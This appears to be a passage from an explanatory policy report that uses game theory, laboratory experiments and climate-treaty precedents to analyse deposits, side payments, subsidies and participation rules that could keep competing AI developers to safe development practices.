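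In a prisoner's dilemma with equal firms, mutual safety can pass this test only if T − R is no larger than P − S. If T were 7 billion instead of 10 billion, paying B 2 billion to stay safe while A races would leave A with 5 billion, less than it earns when both are safe. Firms gain from buying an advantage only when racing alone is very profitable, which is also when they most need an agreement.

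Later work has narrowed the result by changing how the players reach a contract. In the example, A's scheme depends on a refund that B never agreed to. If B could refuse it, A would earn more by being safe than by going fast. B would then go fast and earn 6 billion, leaving A with 5 billion, so A would have done better to keep its original offer. Tore Ellingsen and Elena Paltseva's *Confining the Coase Theorem* (2016) finds that two players can reach an efficient outcome when contracts need the parties' signatures, but that with more than two, some may stay out of the negotiations and benefit from what the others agree. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that efficient outcomes of a certain type survive more often when two players take turns making offers than when they make them simultaneously.

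An escrow scheme for AI developers should therefore restrict which promises the custodian accepts. The custodian could refuse any promise that refunds another firm's payment, or that rewards a rival for staying safe while the payer goes fast. It would also need to know about private deals outside the scheme, since a firm could make the same promises there.

### Promises from a government or philanthropist

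The money could also come from someone who isn't in the race. *k-Implementation* (2003), by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, studies an outside party that can't give the players orders or fine them, but can credibly promise to pay them. This party wants to make a particular outcome the sensible choice for every player while paying as little as possible. In the title, k is the amount it must pay when the players behave as intended.

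They found that k is the sum of what each player could gain by departing alone from the desired outcome. In the base table, each firm could gain 4 billion dollars by abandoning mutual safety, so k is 8 billion. A government could promise each firm 4 billion if both are safe, and a little over 2 billion to a firm that is safe alone. Each firm would then do at least as well by choosing safe as by choosing fast, whatever the other chose. But the government would have to pay the 8 billion every time the scheme worked, and the firms' combined profits before the subsidy would be only 6 billion higher than in a general race. The scheme makes sense only if the public gains enough from the extra safety.

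If the desired outcome is already a Nash equilibrium, k is zero. This is the case in the stag hunt from the previous section, where T is 5 and a firm goes fast only because it fears that its rival will. A philanthropist could promise 2.1 billion dollars to any firm that is safe while its rival is fast. That firm would earn 3.1 billion, slightly more than by joining the race, so it would no longer have a reason to go fast even if it expected its rival to. Both firms would then be safe, and the philanthropist would pay nothing. The money must still exist, and the firms must believe they would receive it, so the philanthropist would probably have to put it in escrow.

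An outside promise of this kind could also fix the rule under which the custodian returns both deposits if both firms go fast. If the outside party promises an additional 2.1 billion dollars to a firm that is safe while the other goes fast, then both firms going fast is no longer an equilibrium. With deposits of 5 billion dollars, the outside party would again expect to pay nothing.

The philanthropist has to judge the game correctly. If T is really 10, the same promise without deposits produces a game of Chicken, in which one firm goes fast and earns 10 billion while the other stays safe and collects the 2.1 billion from the philanthropist. Outsiders can't easily tell which game AI developers are playing, so a philanthropist who expects the promise to cost nothing could end up paying for it while one firm still races.

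### The Pigouvian matchmaker

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, June 2026) proposes a neutral body that would broker deals between AI developers to share computing power, data and some research results. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued that people whose activities harm others should pay a tax equal to the harm.

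Sharing does harm in this model because it speeds up the race. Kapelko builds on Tan's model, in which a developer deploys its AI once the expected value of doing so reaches a threshold. A deal raises that value for both partners, so they reach the threshold sooner and have less time for safety research. The fee equals the resulting increase in expected damage:

Fee = 2(k − 1) × λe^(−λτ) × H / μ

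Here k is the factor by which a deal multiplies the partners' combined value, not Monderer and Tennenholtz's cost as before. H is the damage from a disaster, λ is the rate at which safety research progresses, τ is the time available for that research before deployment, and μ is the rate at which the value of each developer's AI grows.

The fees accumulate in a fund that raises λ. As safety research speeds up, Tan's "suicide region", where developers deploy at an expected loss, shrinks and eventually disappears. Kapelko proves that it disappears in finite time if deals keep flowing and the fund's money is spent mostly on safety. When safety research starts out slow, doubling the number of deals shortens that time only by a factor of about 1.4. Developers could also enter the region before it disappears, so the scheme has to start well before they approach the deployment threshold.

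Participation is voluntary. Kapelko assumes that developers gain more from a deal than they pay in fees, and that arranging one themselves would cost more than using the matchmaker, because they would have to find suitable partners, divide intellectual property and check compliance. A developer that bypassed the matchmaker would lose access to later deals. Kapelko calls the assumption that gains exceed the fee the paper's basic working hypothesis, and gives no figures to support it.

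The fee formula gives some reason to doubt that hypothesis. Both the fee and the gain from a deal are proportional to k − 1, so a more productive deal doesn't make the fee easier to afford. Suppose safety research progresses at a rate of 0.1 a year and has two years to run, while the value of each developer's AI grows by 20 per cent a year. The fee then exceeds the gain from any deal if a disaster would do damage worth more than about 1.2 times the partners' combined value. A global catastrophe would do far more damage than that, so with these numbers nobody would sign. A lower fee would attract customers, but Kapelko acknowledges that the scheme would then subsidise the harm it was meant to prevent.

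The research fund has a weakness too, because some alignment research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that above a critical level of this leakage, safety research cannot win the race, however many deals are made. In a stricter version of the model, expanding the scheme far enough is counterproductive if there is any leakage. The proposed safeguard is to fund only projects whose results correlate weakly with general capability, but no available method reduces the leakage to zero. Kapelko also concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the inputs to the fee, that government AI programmes could ignore the matchmaker, and that a sudden jump in capabilities could come before the fund has had much effect.

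The matchmaker also does not reward safe conduct. Its fee depends on how much a deal accelerates the race, so a developer could pay the fee in full and still skip the safety tests it committed to run.

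## Would firms join, and what if some stay out?

A deposit gives a firm a reason to keep an agreement only after the firm has paid it, and no firm has to pay. Two firms can largely solve this problem by having the custodian return any deposit unless both have paid. With more firms, one can stay out and profit while the others join and slow down.

### An agreement that only some firms join

Suppose five developers are considering a safety agreement. Being safe costs a firm 5 billion dollars. It also lowers the risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry, and this reduction in risk is worth 2 billion to each of the five firms. The table shows profits in billions of dollars, relative to what firms would earn if all five raced. The figures are again illustrative, and for now no firm takes customers from another.

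| Number of safe firms | Each safe firm earns | Each fast firm earns | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 25 |

A firm that goes fast saves 5 billion dollars and gives up the 2 billion it would have gained from its own caution, so it ends up 3 billion ahead whatever the others do. Without deposits, all five firms go fast and earn nothing, though each could have earned 5 billion if all had been cautious. A deposit above 3 billion removes a member's reason to break the agreement.

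The agreement could also include a minimum participation clause, under which it takes effect only once a stated number of firms have joined. If the number is three and three firms join, each earns 1 billion. None of them wants to leave, because the agreement would lapse and the firm that left would earn nothing. The two outsiders earn 6 billion each. An outsider that joined would be the fourth safe firm and earn only 3 billion, so it stays out. Larger deposits would not change this, because outsiders don't pay deposits.

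*Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2012) shows more generally that if the minimum is high enough for members to gain, and players don't choose at random, either exactly that number join or nobody does. Nobody joining is an equilibrium because a firm that expects no others to join gains nothing by signing alone. The theory doesn't determine which three of the five firms join, and since each would rather be one of the two outside, they may all wait for the others.

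### Requiring every firm to join

If a clause requires all five firms to join, any one of them can end the agreement by refusing. Once the other four have joined, the fifth therefore earns 5 billion dollars by joining and nothing by refusing. If the minimum were four, one firm would still stay out and earn 8 billion dollars, while the members earned 3 billion each.

Gerber and colleagues compared such clauses in an experiment with 196 people in groups of four, using the same ratio of benefit to cost as in the example. Groups reached an agreement in 57 per cent of rounds when all four had to join and in 44 per cent when three were enough, a difference that could be due to chance. People were more willing to join under the stricter rule, which offset the fact that a single refusal could block the agreement. Members had to contribute in full, so the result concerns only the decision to join.

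If the agreement requires every firm to join, any one of them can block it. Suppose one of the five sees less danger in racing and values each safe firm at 0.8 billion dollars instead of 2 billion. If all five were safe, it would gain 4 billion and spend 5 billion, so it refuses, and the other four each miss out on a net gain of 5 billion. They could bring it in with a side payment of just over 1 billion. But they would gain 20 billion in total if it joined, so it can hold out for far more, and a firm that wants the agreement can pretend not to in order to get a payment.

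Climate negotiators faced a similar deadlock. According to *The political feasibility of potent enforcement in a post-Kyoto climate agreement*, the United States refused to accept emissions targets unless emerging economies such as China and India did too, while China and India wanted developed countries to go first. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, set a weaker condition for taking effect, requiring ratification by at least 55 parties responsible for at least 55 per cent of emissions in 1990. An AI agreement could similarly weight firms by computing power, so that a small developer could not block it.

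The firms could also try for an agreement among all five and settle for three if that failed. A firm might then refuse at first, hoping to be one of the two outsiders. Assuming the smaller agreement did form, the firm would gain by refusing only if it thought its chance of staying outside was above 80 per cent, because it might end up as a member earning 1 billion. With a fallback to four firms, that threshold would drop to 40 per cent. The three-firm fallback, though worse, is therefore safer to write into the contract, as long as the firms believe they would use it.

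### Deposit schemes for climate treaties

Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, proposed a deposit scheme that takes effect only if everyone joins. They designed it for cases such as climate treaties, where no authority has power over the parties. Each party first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all pay, the institution later refunds those who contribute their agreed share and keeps the deposits of those who don't. If anyone doesn't pay, it refunds everyone who did, and the parties act as they would have without the scheme.

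An earlier version of the article, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), proves that full participation is an equilibrium under two conditions:

- Each party's deposit exceeds the cost of its contribution minus its own benefit from that contribution.
- Each party gains more when everyone contributes than its own contribution costs.

In the five-firm example, the first condition requires a deposit of more than 3 billion dollars (5 − 2). The second condition holds because each firm gains 10 billion from universal safety and spends 5 billion. The second condition fails for the firm that values each safe firm at only 0.8 billion, so no deposit could induce it to join.

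The parties can differ, since each can have its own share and deposit. But each must be able to afford both at once, which in the example means having more than 8 billion dollars available. Gerber and Wichardt suggest that parties short of money proceed in smaller steps and get their deposits back after each. They also point out that the institution can require a depositor to prove that it contributed, whereas an authority that imposes a fine normally has to prove the offence.

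In *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* (2012), the political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed a deposit scheme for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Each country would pay a substantial sum when it ratified the treaty and add to it every year until the period covered by its emissions target began. At the end of that period, it would get everything back if it had met its target and lose some or all of the money if it hadn't. They recommend a deposit at least as large as the cost of cutting emissions. In the five-firm example, that would be at least 5 billion dollars, which is more than the 3 billion needed.

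A deposit of that size makes members comply, but it doesn't give countries a reason to join. *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system* (McEvoy 2013) likewise begins with compliance, which requires a penalty that is large enough to deter violations and that someone will actually impose. It treats partial participation as a further complication. A deposit treaty will attract every country only if each one also gains more from the complete agreement than it spends, and expects the agreement to fail if it stays out.

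Deposits could have addressed only some of the Kyoto Protocol's problems with participation. *Can Climate Change Negotiations Succeed?* (Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre 2013) recounts that the United States never ratified the treaty, Canada ratified and then withdrew, and Russia and Ukraine accepted lenient targets. A deposit could have deterred Canada from withdrawing if the forfeiture rule treated withdrawal as a breach. It would not have bound the United States, and Russia could have recovered its deposit with little effort. Similarly, an AI developer could recover its deposit without doing anything new if it were allowed to join by promising only tests that it already planned to run.

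Hovi did not expect governments to adopt his scheme. In *Effective climate agreement not likely* (Amundsen, Lie and colleagues, 2014), he says that some important countries oppose strong penalties on principle or because they know they might face them, and that the United Nations decides by consensus, which gives those countries a veto. AI developers could start a scheme without every firm's consent, but a firm that doubted it could pass the tests would have the same reason to resist a large deposit.

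### Making it safe to pay in first

The first firm to pay risks very little if it gets a full refund when the others don't follow. Gerber and Wichardt show that even a small fee changes this. Suppose the custodian keeps $100 million of each deposit to cover its costs. A firm that pays while the others refuse would lose that amount, so if each firm expects the others to refuse, none will pay.

The refund rule makes the scheme an assurance contract, in which a pledge binds only if enough others pledge too. In 1998 the economist Alex Tabarrok devised a stronger version, the "dominant assurance contract" or refund bonus, in which the organiser promises to pay a bonus on top of the refund to everyone who pledged if too few people do.

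Suppose a philanthropist promises that if fewer than five firms pay their deposits, each firm that did pay will receive 0.5 billion dollars. A firm that pays then earns 4.9 billion after the fee if the other four also pay, and 0.4 billion if any of them doesn't. A firm that refuses earns nothing in either case. All five firms therefore pay, and the philanthropist pays nothing. The promise could cost at most 2 billion, if four firms paid and one refused. That could easily happen if one of the five saw little danger in racing.

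A refund bonus would do less for an agreement that needed only three of the five firms. Firms would no longer have to fear that too few others would join, so the bonus would prevent the outcome in which nobody joins. But once three had joined, the other two would still earn more outside, so each firm would still have a reason to stay out and hope that enough others join.

Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* that the mechanism works in laboratory tests he ran with two colleagues. He invented the mechanism and is summarizing his own work. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009), a separate experiment on thresholds without refund bonuses, found that people often failed to coordinate even when they could get refunds.

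A related proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would apply conditional pledges to individual researchers. Each would agree to stop work on making AI more capable for some months if enough colleagues at every leading laboratory also signed. The organisers would publish the number of signers but keep their names secret until the pledge took effect, which would protect early signers from their employers. A custodian could do the same for firms by collecting confidential offers to join and announcing them only when there were enough. If too few firms offered, their investors would not learn that they had been willing to slow down.

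### A model in which developers can decline to commit

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which only firms that have committed to safety face penalties. Two firms compete for a large prize. An unsafe firm moves s times as fast as a safe one, but if it wins, it loses everything in a disaster with probability p. Before the race, each firm can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both do. A firm that commits and then races unsafely loses some of its speed as a penalty, while a firm that declines can race unsafely without penalty.

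Two unsafe players finish s times as quickly as two safe ones but lose their winnings with probability p. Both therefore do better if both are safe when p is above 1 − 1/s. The researchers assumed that players tend to copy whoever earns most. Without commitments or penalties, copying leads to safety only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, players face a dilemma when p is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

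When players could commit, most declined at low risk and went fast. In the lower part of the dilemma range, the most common strategy was to commit, be safe with a partner who had also committed, penalise that partner for cheating, and go fast against anyone who declined. At higher risks, players were safe without any commitment. Penalising all unsafe players, whether or not they had committed, could work worse than penalising only those who broke a commitment. When these broader penalties were severe and barely slowed the punisher, they slowed the race even at low risk, where both players would have gained from speed. But commitments did not stop all cheating if punishing a cheat slowed the punisher too much.

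These results favour letting firms decline without penalty, but they depend on there being only two players. A player who goes fast against a rival who declines denies that rival an advantage, which has the same effect as a clause requiring everyone to join. But a developer that trains one model for the whole market can't go fast against some rivals and stay safe towards others. The game also leaves out harm to the public. A disaster hurts only the player who took the risk, so racing at "low risk" looks better than it would if other people also suffered.

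### Which AI developers would stay out?

Foreign laboratories are the hardest to bring in. The researchers' pledge lists seven laboratories, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and its author asks whether a version without the Chinese laboratories would still be worthwhile. A Chinese developer might need its government's permission to send money to a foreign custodian or admit foreign inspectors. Hovi said in 2014 that China was not prepared to accept international monitoring even of its emissions, and AI is more closely tied to national security. An American developer might face similar objections from the US government.

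Open-weight developers pose a different problem because they publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to run or modify. Nobody can recall published weights, and a company too small to interest the custodian can start from them instead of training its own model. One open-weight developer that stays out could therefore undermine an agreement more than its size or sales would suggest.

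Even a clause requiring every current developer to join would not cover companies founded later. A slowdown also makes entry more attractive, because newcomers have less catching up to do. A member might even invest in a new company and let it race on the member's behalf. The forfeiture rule could count this as a breach, but the custodian would have to detect it.

Many firms would refuse to join if an outsider catching up could force them to choose between losing their deposits and losing the market. The agreement could release members, with a full refund, once an outsider came within a stated distance of the leading model. This would make joining safer, but it would also give a member that regretted joining a reason to help an outsider catch up.

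Members or governments could instead penalise firms that stay out. *The political feasibility of potent enforcement* discusses trade restrictions on countries that refuse to join a climate agreement, which members can adopt without those countries' consent. Reluctant countries are likely to block strong penalties if they join the negotiations from the start, so the article favours starting with a willing group that adopts the penalties and then draws the others in. The equivalent for AI would be to deny outsiders advanced chips or cloud computing. A government could do this more easily than rival firms, whose agreement to exclude a competitor might break competition law.

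### When an agreement among a few leaders is worth having

The first version of the five-firm example makes small agreements look better than they are, because outsiders take no business from members. Suppose instead that each fast firm takes $1 billion of business from each safe one.

| Number of members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

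An agreement among only three firms would now leave them worse off than a general race, though four would still gain from an agreement. The deposit must also rise from just over 3 billion to just over 7 billion, because a member that breaks the agreement saves on safety and also takes business from its rivals. If each fast firm took 3 billion or more from each safe one, only an agreement among all five would leave its members better off.

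A small agreement is worth more when its members account for most of the danger. Hovi and colleagues note that the number of countries in a climate treaty matters less than their share of emissions, and that the G20 countries produce about 80 per cent of the total. Suppose that two of the five developers are far ahead, and that each benefits every firm by 4 billion dollars, instead of 2 billion, by being safe. If outsiders take no business from them, these two can gain 3 billion each from an agreement of their own, whereas two safe firms in the original example lost 1 billion each. A deposit of just over 1 billion would be enough to hold them to the agreement.

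Leaders are the main source of danger only while they stay ahead. If the others continue at their old pace, a four-month lead lasts four months if the leaders stop completely and eight if they slow to half speed. It might last longer, since followers that build on the leaders' research would have less to copy. Once the lead is gone, firms outside the agreement have the most advanced models, which could leave the public worse off than having no agreement.

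One commenter on the researchers' pledge used the trend in an index of AI capabilities to estimate that laboratories the commenter distrusted, including Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader. The estimate is rough, and a single release could change it. If it is about right, the leaders could delay a training run by six weeks to finish their tests, as Anthropic did, without losing their lead, but to keep it through a year-long pause they would need the followers to join.

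## How can deposits work in a race that lasts for years?

In the examples so far, each firm chose only once between safe and fast development, but a developer in a real race faces that choice with every new model. This gives it a reason to keep its word even without a deposit, because cheating now could end a profitable agreement. That reason weakens as the race nears its end, which is when deposits matter most.

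### Why a known end undoes cooperation

Suppose two firms play the base table repeatedly, and each threatens to go fast permanently if the other ever goes fast. A firm that cheats gains 4 billion dollars in that round, but earns 3 billion instead of 6 in every later one. If it cares enough about later rounds, it stays safe. Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of this in their model of two AI firms. As long as the risk of disaster stays below a certain ceiling, the threat of an endless race can keep both firms at the pace of safety research. The threat works if and only if each firm would always earn more by keeping to that pace than by racing.

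The threat fails if both firms know which round is the last. Suppose there are three rounds. In the third, neither firm has any future cooperation to lose, so both go fast, as they would in a single round. In the second, both know that the third will be a race whatever they do, so they gain nothing by holding back and go fast again. The same reasoning applies to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it applies however many rounds there are.

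According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, real people play long games of known length much as they play games with no fixed end, except in the last few rounds. Backward induction requires each player to be certain that the other is perfectly rational, and to stay certain after watching it cooperate many times, which a perfectly rational player would supposedly never do. If a player even slightly suspects that its opponent simply copies its last move, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end, but also many with very little cooperation.

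The AI race has no scheduled last round, which helps, but the threat of a permanent race can still fail if a firm believes the end is near. Suppose the discount factor is 0.95, so that a billion dollars in the next round is worth 950 million now. (If a round lasts six months, that is a discount rate of about 11 per cent a year.) In the base table, the threat then deters a firm from racing only if the firm puts the chance of another round at 60 per cent or more. A developer might expect its next model to settle the race, perhaps by building successors faster than any rival could follow, and would then treat that round as the last.

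### A deposit after every round

In *Refundable Deposits*, published in August 2026, Giulio Salizzoni and four co-authors use deposits to replace the missing future. Their game has a fixed number of rounds, and each round has three steps:

1. The players choose their actions at the same time. Here, each firm chooses safe or fast.
2. Each firm sees what the other did and receives its profit.
3. Each firm decides whether to pay the custodian the deposit scheduled for that round, and sees whether the other has paid.

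After the last round, the custodian returns the money without interest, following a rule it announced before the first round. If both firms were safe and paid in every round, both get everything back. The first firm to go fast or miss a payment loses all it has paid in, while the other recovers its own money. After that first breach, both go fast and pay nothing more. If both break the agreement in the same round, one of them is arbitrarily treated as the first. Under a real contract, both could forfeit their deposits in that case, since the proof only has to show that neither firm gains by cheating alone.

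Only the custodian has to commit itself in advance. The firms make each payment because paying is in their interest at that moment.

The theorem covers any pattern of behaviour that the threat of permanent racing could sustain in an endless game. At every round, a firm must expect more from following the pattern forever than from cheating once and racing ever after, and the difference must never fall below some fixed positive amount. For mutual safety in the base table, with discount factor δ, this means:

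R / (1 − δ) > T + δP / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.95, the left side is 120 and the right side is 67, so the condition holds. It holds for any δ above 4/7, or about 0.57.

Salizzoni and his co-authors prove that for any such pattern, if a finite game has enough rounds, some schedule of deposits makes following the pattern and paying on time a subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no firm could gain by changing its plan at any point, even after someone has cheated.

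The researchers then calculated how many rounds a prisoner's dilemma needs. They rescaled the payoffs so that a firm earns 0 when both race, 1 when it cheats alone, and r when both cooperate. If r is below 1 − δ, no number of rounds is enough. If r is well above 1 − δ, two rounds are enough, and the number rises as r gets closer to 1 − δ. Two or three rounds were enough for most of the prisoner's dilemmas they took from earlier studies. They also found that the final refund can never be smaller than 1 − r, the temptation gain in a single round, however long the game lasts and however patient the players are. In the base table that is $4 billion, so repetition doesn't reduce the sum the custodian must hold at the end.

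### The base table over three rounds

Suppose each firm pays $1.35 billion after round one and $2.65 billion after round two, and gets $4 billion back after round three. The table compares what a firm can expect from each round onwards, in billions of dollars valued at that round. If a firm goes fast, it stops paying deposits and gets no refund, and both firms race in any remaining rounds.

| Round | Stay safe and keep paying | Go fast |
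|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 − 1.35 + 0.95 × 12.85 = 16.86 | 10 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.9025 × 3 = 15.56 |
| 2 | 6 − 2.65 + 0.95 × 10 = 12.85 | 10 + 0.95 × 3 = 12.85 |
| 3 | 6 + 4 = 10 | 10 |

In round three, the refund equals what a firm would gain by cheating. In round two, a firm that cheats avoids paying $2.65 billion but loses the refund and the profits of a safe third round, so cheating and staying safe are again worth the same. In round one, staying safe is worth $1.3 billion more than cheating. The deposits are therefore just large enough, and they cost each firm about $258 million in lost time value. Three rounds of mutual safety are worth about $8.6 billion more than three rounds of racing.

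A firm that is indifferent between keeping an agreement and breaking it can't be relied on to keep it. If staying safe had to be worth at least $0.5 billion more than breaking the agreement in every round, the first payment would rise from $1.35 billion to about $1.88 billion, and the second would fall slightly, to about $2.63 billion. A safety margin thus brings payments forward, as the researchers found more generally.

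Two rounds are not enough to deter cheating in the first. The custodian holds nothing during round one, so only the prospect of later cooperation restrains the firms. A firm that cheats then would gain 4 billion dollars and lose 3 billion in round-two profit, which is worth 2.85 billion in round one. No deposit after round one can close this gap, because it would only make staying in the agreement more expensive. A third round would add 2.71 billion to the loss, bringing it to 5.56 billion, which is more than the firm would gain.

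The firms could make two rounds work by paying the first 1.35 billion before they start, which would put them in the position the table shows at the beginning of round two. A developer that thinks its next model may decide the race should therefore have to pay its deposit before it begins training. A deposit paid afterwards would come too late to influence the most important choice.

### When to collect the deposits

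The proof of the theorem uses the same small payment in every round. If each firm pays 100 million dollars a round and the discount factor is 0.95, the present value of a firm's payments never exceeds 2 billion dollars (0.1 ÷ 0.05), however long the game lasts, because distant payments are worth almost nothing today. But the firm's balance with the custodian keeps growing, to 4 billion after 40 rounds and 10 billion after 100. In a long enough game, firms can therefore build up whatever final stake they need at a limited present cost.

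Equal payments simplify the proof but are wasteful in practice. The proof's formula requires more than 2,000 rounds for the base table, where three are enough, and the researchers acknowledge that their threshold is far from tight.

Deposits cost less when a firm makes them later, because it gets back every dollar and its only cost is going without the money until then. A dollar deposited after round t of a game with N rounds costs the firm δ^(t−1) − δ^(N−1) in present value, which falls as t rises and reaches zero in the last round. In a game of 41 rounds, depositing 100 million dollars every round would cost a firm about 1.2 billion. It could instead deposit nothing until round 39, then make the two deposits from the three-round example, at a present cost of about 37 million. It needs no deposit before then, because the prospect of losing future cooperation is enough to keep it cooperating.

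But the custodian can collect late only if it knows when the race is about to end. If an unexpected breakthrough ended the race in round 20, the firms would face their greatest temptation with no money at stake. The leading firm might also see the end coming before anyone else. The simplest protection is to hold the full 4 billion from the start, which would cost each firm 0.2 billion a round in lost time value. In the base table, the firms can afford this because mutual safety is worth 3 billion more per round than racing. It would cost them nothing if the custodian passed on interest at their own discount rate. The researchers favour earlier payments where the main danger is that a party withdraws early.

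Early payments can strain a firm's cash. In their cheapest schedules, the researchers capped each deposit at what the player earned in that round. A tighter cap spreads the payments over more rounds and makes them start earlier.

### What the theorem assumes

*Refundable Deposits* assumes that everyone sees every action immediately, but AI developers can hide what they do for months. Suppose a breach is discovered only one round later. A custodian that returned the money right after round three would not yet know what the firms had just done, so no deposit could deter cheating in that round. If the custodian waited one more round, a deposit could work, but it would have to be larger, because a firm that cheated in round two could cheat again in round three before anyone reacted, for a total gain worth 7.8 billion dollars. Deterring this would take a deposit of about 8.6 billion at the start,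 more than twice as much as before.

Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no deposits. At high levels of risk, though, the firms in their model can keep to a safe pace no matter how long the delay is.

Salizzoni and his co-authors also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. The payoffs can change over time, as in their example of a fishery-like resource whose stock varies, but the gain from cheating must have an upper limit. AI developers would have to base their deposits on uncertain profit forecasts, and a breakthrough could raise the gain from cheating above any deposit.

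Finally, the custodian must keep its word and stay solvent. The researchers acknowledge that they have moved the commitment problem from the players to the custodian rather than removed it.

Even with all this in place, racing in every round remains an equilibrium alongside mutual safety. If each firm expects the other to go fast and pay nothing, neither gains by being safe or by paying a deposit. As in a single round, the firms could rule out this equilibrium with deposits that a fast firm loses whatever its rival did. But staying safe against a rival that always races costs $2 billion a round, so over three rounds the deposit would have to exceed $6.3 billion.

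The punishment for cheating also harms the public, because a single breach sets off a race that lasts until the end of the game. The researchers consider a milder response in a game with many players, where some players keep cooperating after another has cheated. The cheater then keeps benefiting from their restraint, so the deposit must be larger.

The earlier example of five firms, in the version where no firm takes customers from another, shows how much larger the deposit must be. If a breach leads to a general race, a deposit of just over 3 billion dollars is still enough, however many rounds remain. If the other four firms stay safe, a firm that cheats in the first of three rounds gains 3 billion in each round, so each firm would have to deposit about 9.5 billion at the start. With deposits that large, one firm's misconduct would no longer lead the other four to abandon safety.

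### When should the custodian return the money?

Once a firm has its money back, the deposit no longer restrains it. If the race continues past the refund date, that date has the same effect as a known last round, because a firm can behave well until then and go fast afterward.

Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this problem for governments in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative ideas is that the United States could deposit money or other assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. They point out that an aggressive government could wait for its refund and attack directly afterwards, whether the refund came on a fixed date or when AI reached a certain level of capability.

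Their first remedy is to keep the asset permanently but let the depositor go on using it, as with computer chips housed in another country. The second is to return the asset only well after the United States reaches a given threshold in AI development. This does not bind the United States forever, but it gives its rivals a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

The second remedy could work for firms with some changes. Developers might agree that the custodian will return all deposits two years after a model first passes an agreed test of its ability to do AI research without human help. The clock should start when any developer's model passes, whether or not that developer has joined, because if each firm's refund depended on its own progress, a firm could get its money back sooner by going faster. The deposit would then encourage the racing it was meant to prevent.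 An industry-wide threshold still gives the leader a slight reason to hurry, but getting a 4 billion dollar refund a year earlier would be worth only about 0.4 billion dollars at the discount rate used above.

The waiting period would also give a legislature time to act. A leading developer might lock up billions of dollars for that purpose, but it has little reason to do so just to let its competitors catch up. If governments adopted the kind of law that Amodei has asked for, with penalties for unsafe development, the custodian could return the deposits on the day those penalties took effect, so the firms would always have something to lose. If the law never came, the firms would need another end date, and the original problem would return.

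Unlike a state's promise never to attack, a firm's promise to finish certain tests before a training run can be completed. Once an assessor confirms that the tests are done, the firm has earned its refund for that run. But it might then take the money and refuse to join the agreement for the next, more valuable model. *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* leaves a similar gap, because a country that has received its refund has nothing at stake in the next period unless the treaty collects a new deposit.

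The custodian could close the gap by carrying the deposit over from one training run to the next. A firm that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give notice, perhaps a year in advance, and would remain bound until the notice period ended. Its rivals would have time to prepare, much as rival states would during the waiting period that Patell and Guest propose. The notice period should be longer than it takes to train a new model and discover a breach. Otherwise, a firm could go fast during its last months in the agreement and recover its deposit before anyone found out.

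The custodian might also return part of the deposit as the race goes on. Deng shows that after each stage the deposit can fall to what the remaining stages require. In one example, two players follow a 29-round plan in which both cooperate in one round and take turns giving way in the others. The deposits start at 6 and 20, fall to 2 and 4 after the round of mutual cooperation, and end at 2 and 2. They can fall because the round in which the players are most tempted to break the plan comes first.

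In the base table every round is equally tempting, so Deng's rule would not release any money before the last round. Among AI developers, later models will probably be worth more than earlier ones, so the deposit would have to grow. Patell and Guest suggest that a state's deposit could increase as its economy grows. Similarly, each AI developer could add to its deposit before every larger training run, so that a firm unwilling to pay more would reveal this before the run began.

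## Have deposits and side payments worked in experiments and in practice?

In laboratory experiments, deposits have worked best when everyone in a group had to pay one and anyone who cheated was sure to lose it. Payments between players have also raised cooperation, though less dependably. Two experiments from 2026 simulate a race to develop AI, but their players could neither post deposits nor pay each other. The closest evidence from real companies comes from cartels whose members agreed to pay fines if they cheated.

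### Group agreements with deposits

Economists usually test group agreements with a public goods game. Each player decides whether to put money into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, including those who put nothing in. Suppose eight players have a dollar each and the experimenter multiplies the pot by four. If everyone contributes, each player gets $4. But each contributed dollar returns only 50 cents to its contributor, so a player who keeps the dollar is 50 cents better off whatever the others do. The five-firm example has the same structure, and *Refundable Deposits* describes such games as a standard model of climate dilemmas.

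Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, added a deposit to this game. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay the deposit. If enough joined, the members chose whether to contribute as agreed, and those who did got their deposits back. If too few joined, those who had paid got their deposits back at once, and everyone played the ordinary game. When the agreement required every player to join, groups earned almost the maximum possible. When it required only some players to join, the deposits helped far less and in some cases disrupted cooperation.

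The theory of participation predicts part of this result, because a partial agreement lets some players stay outside and profit from the others' contributions. It is more surprising that a deposit scheme could do harm. Some players may have been willing to contribute out of goodwill until the agreement allowed others to stay out openly. For AI developers, the encouraging result therefore applies to agreements that any single firm can block.

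Gerber and colleagues found a much smaller difference between full and partial participation, but their experiment had no deposits and did not let members break the agreement.

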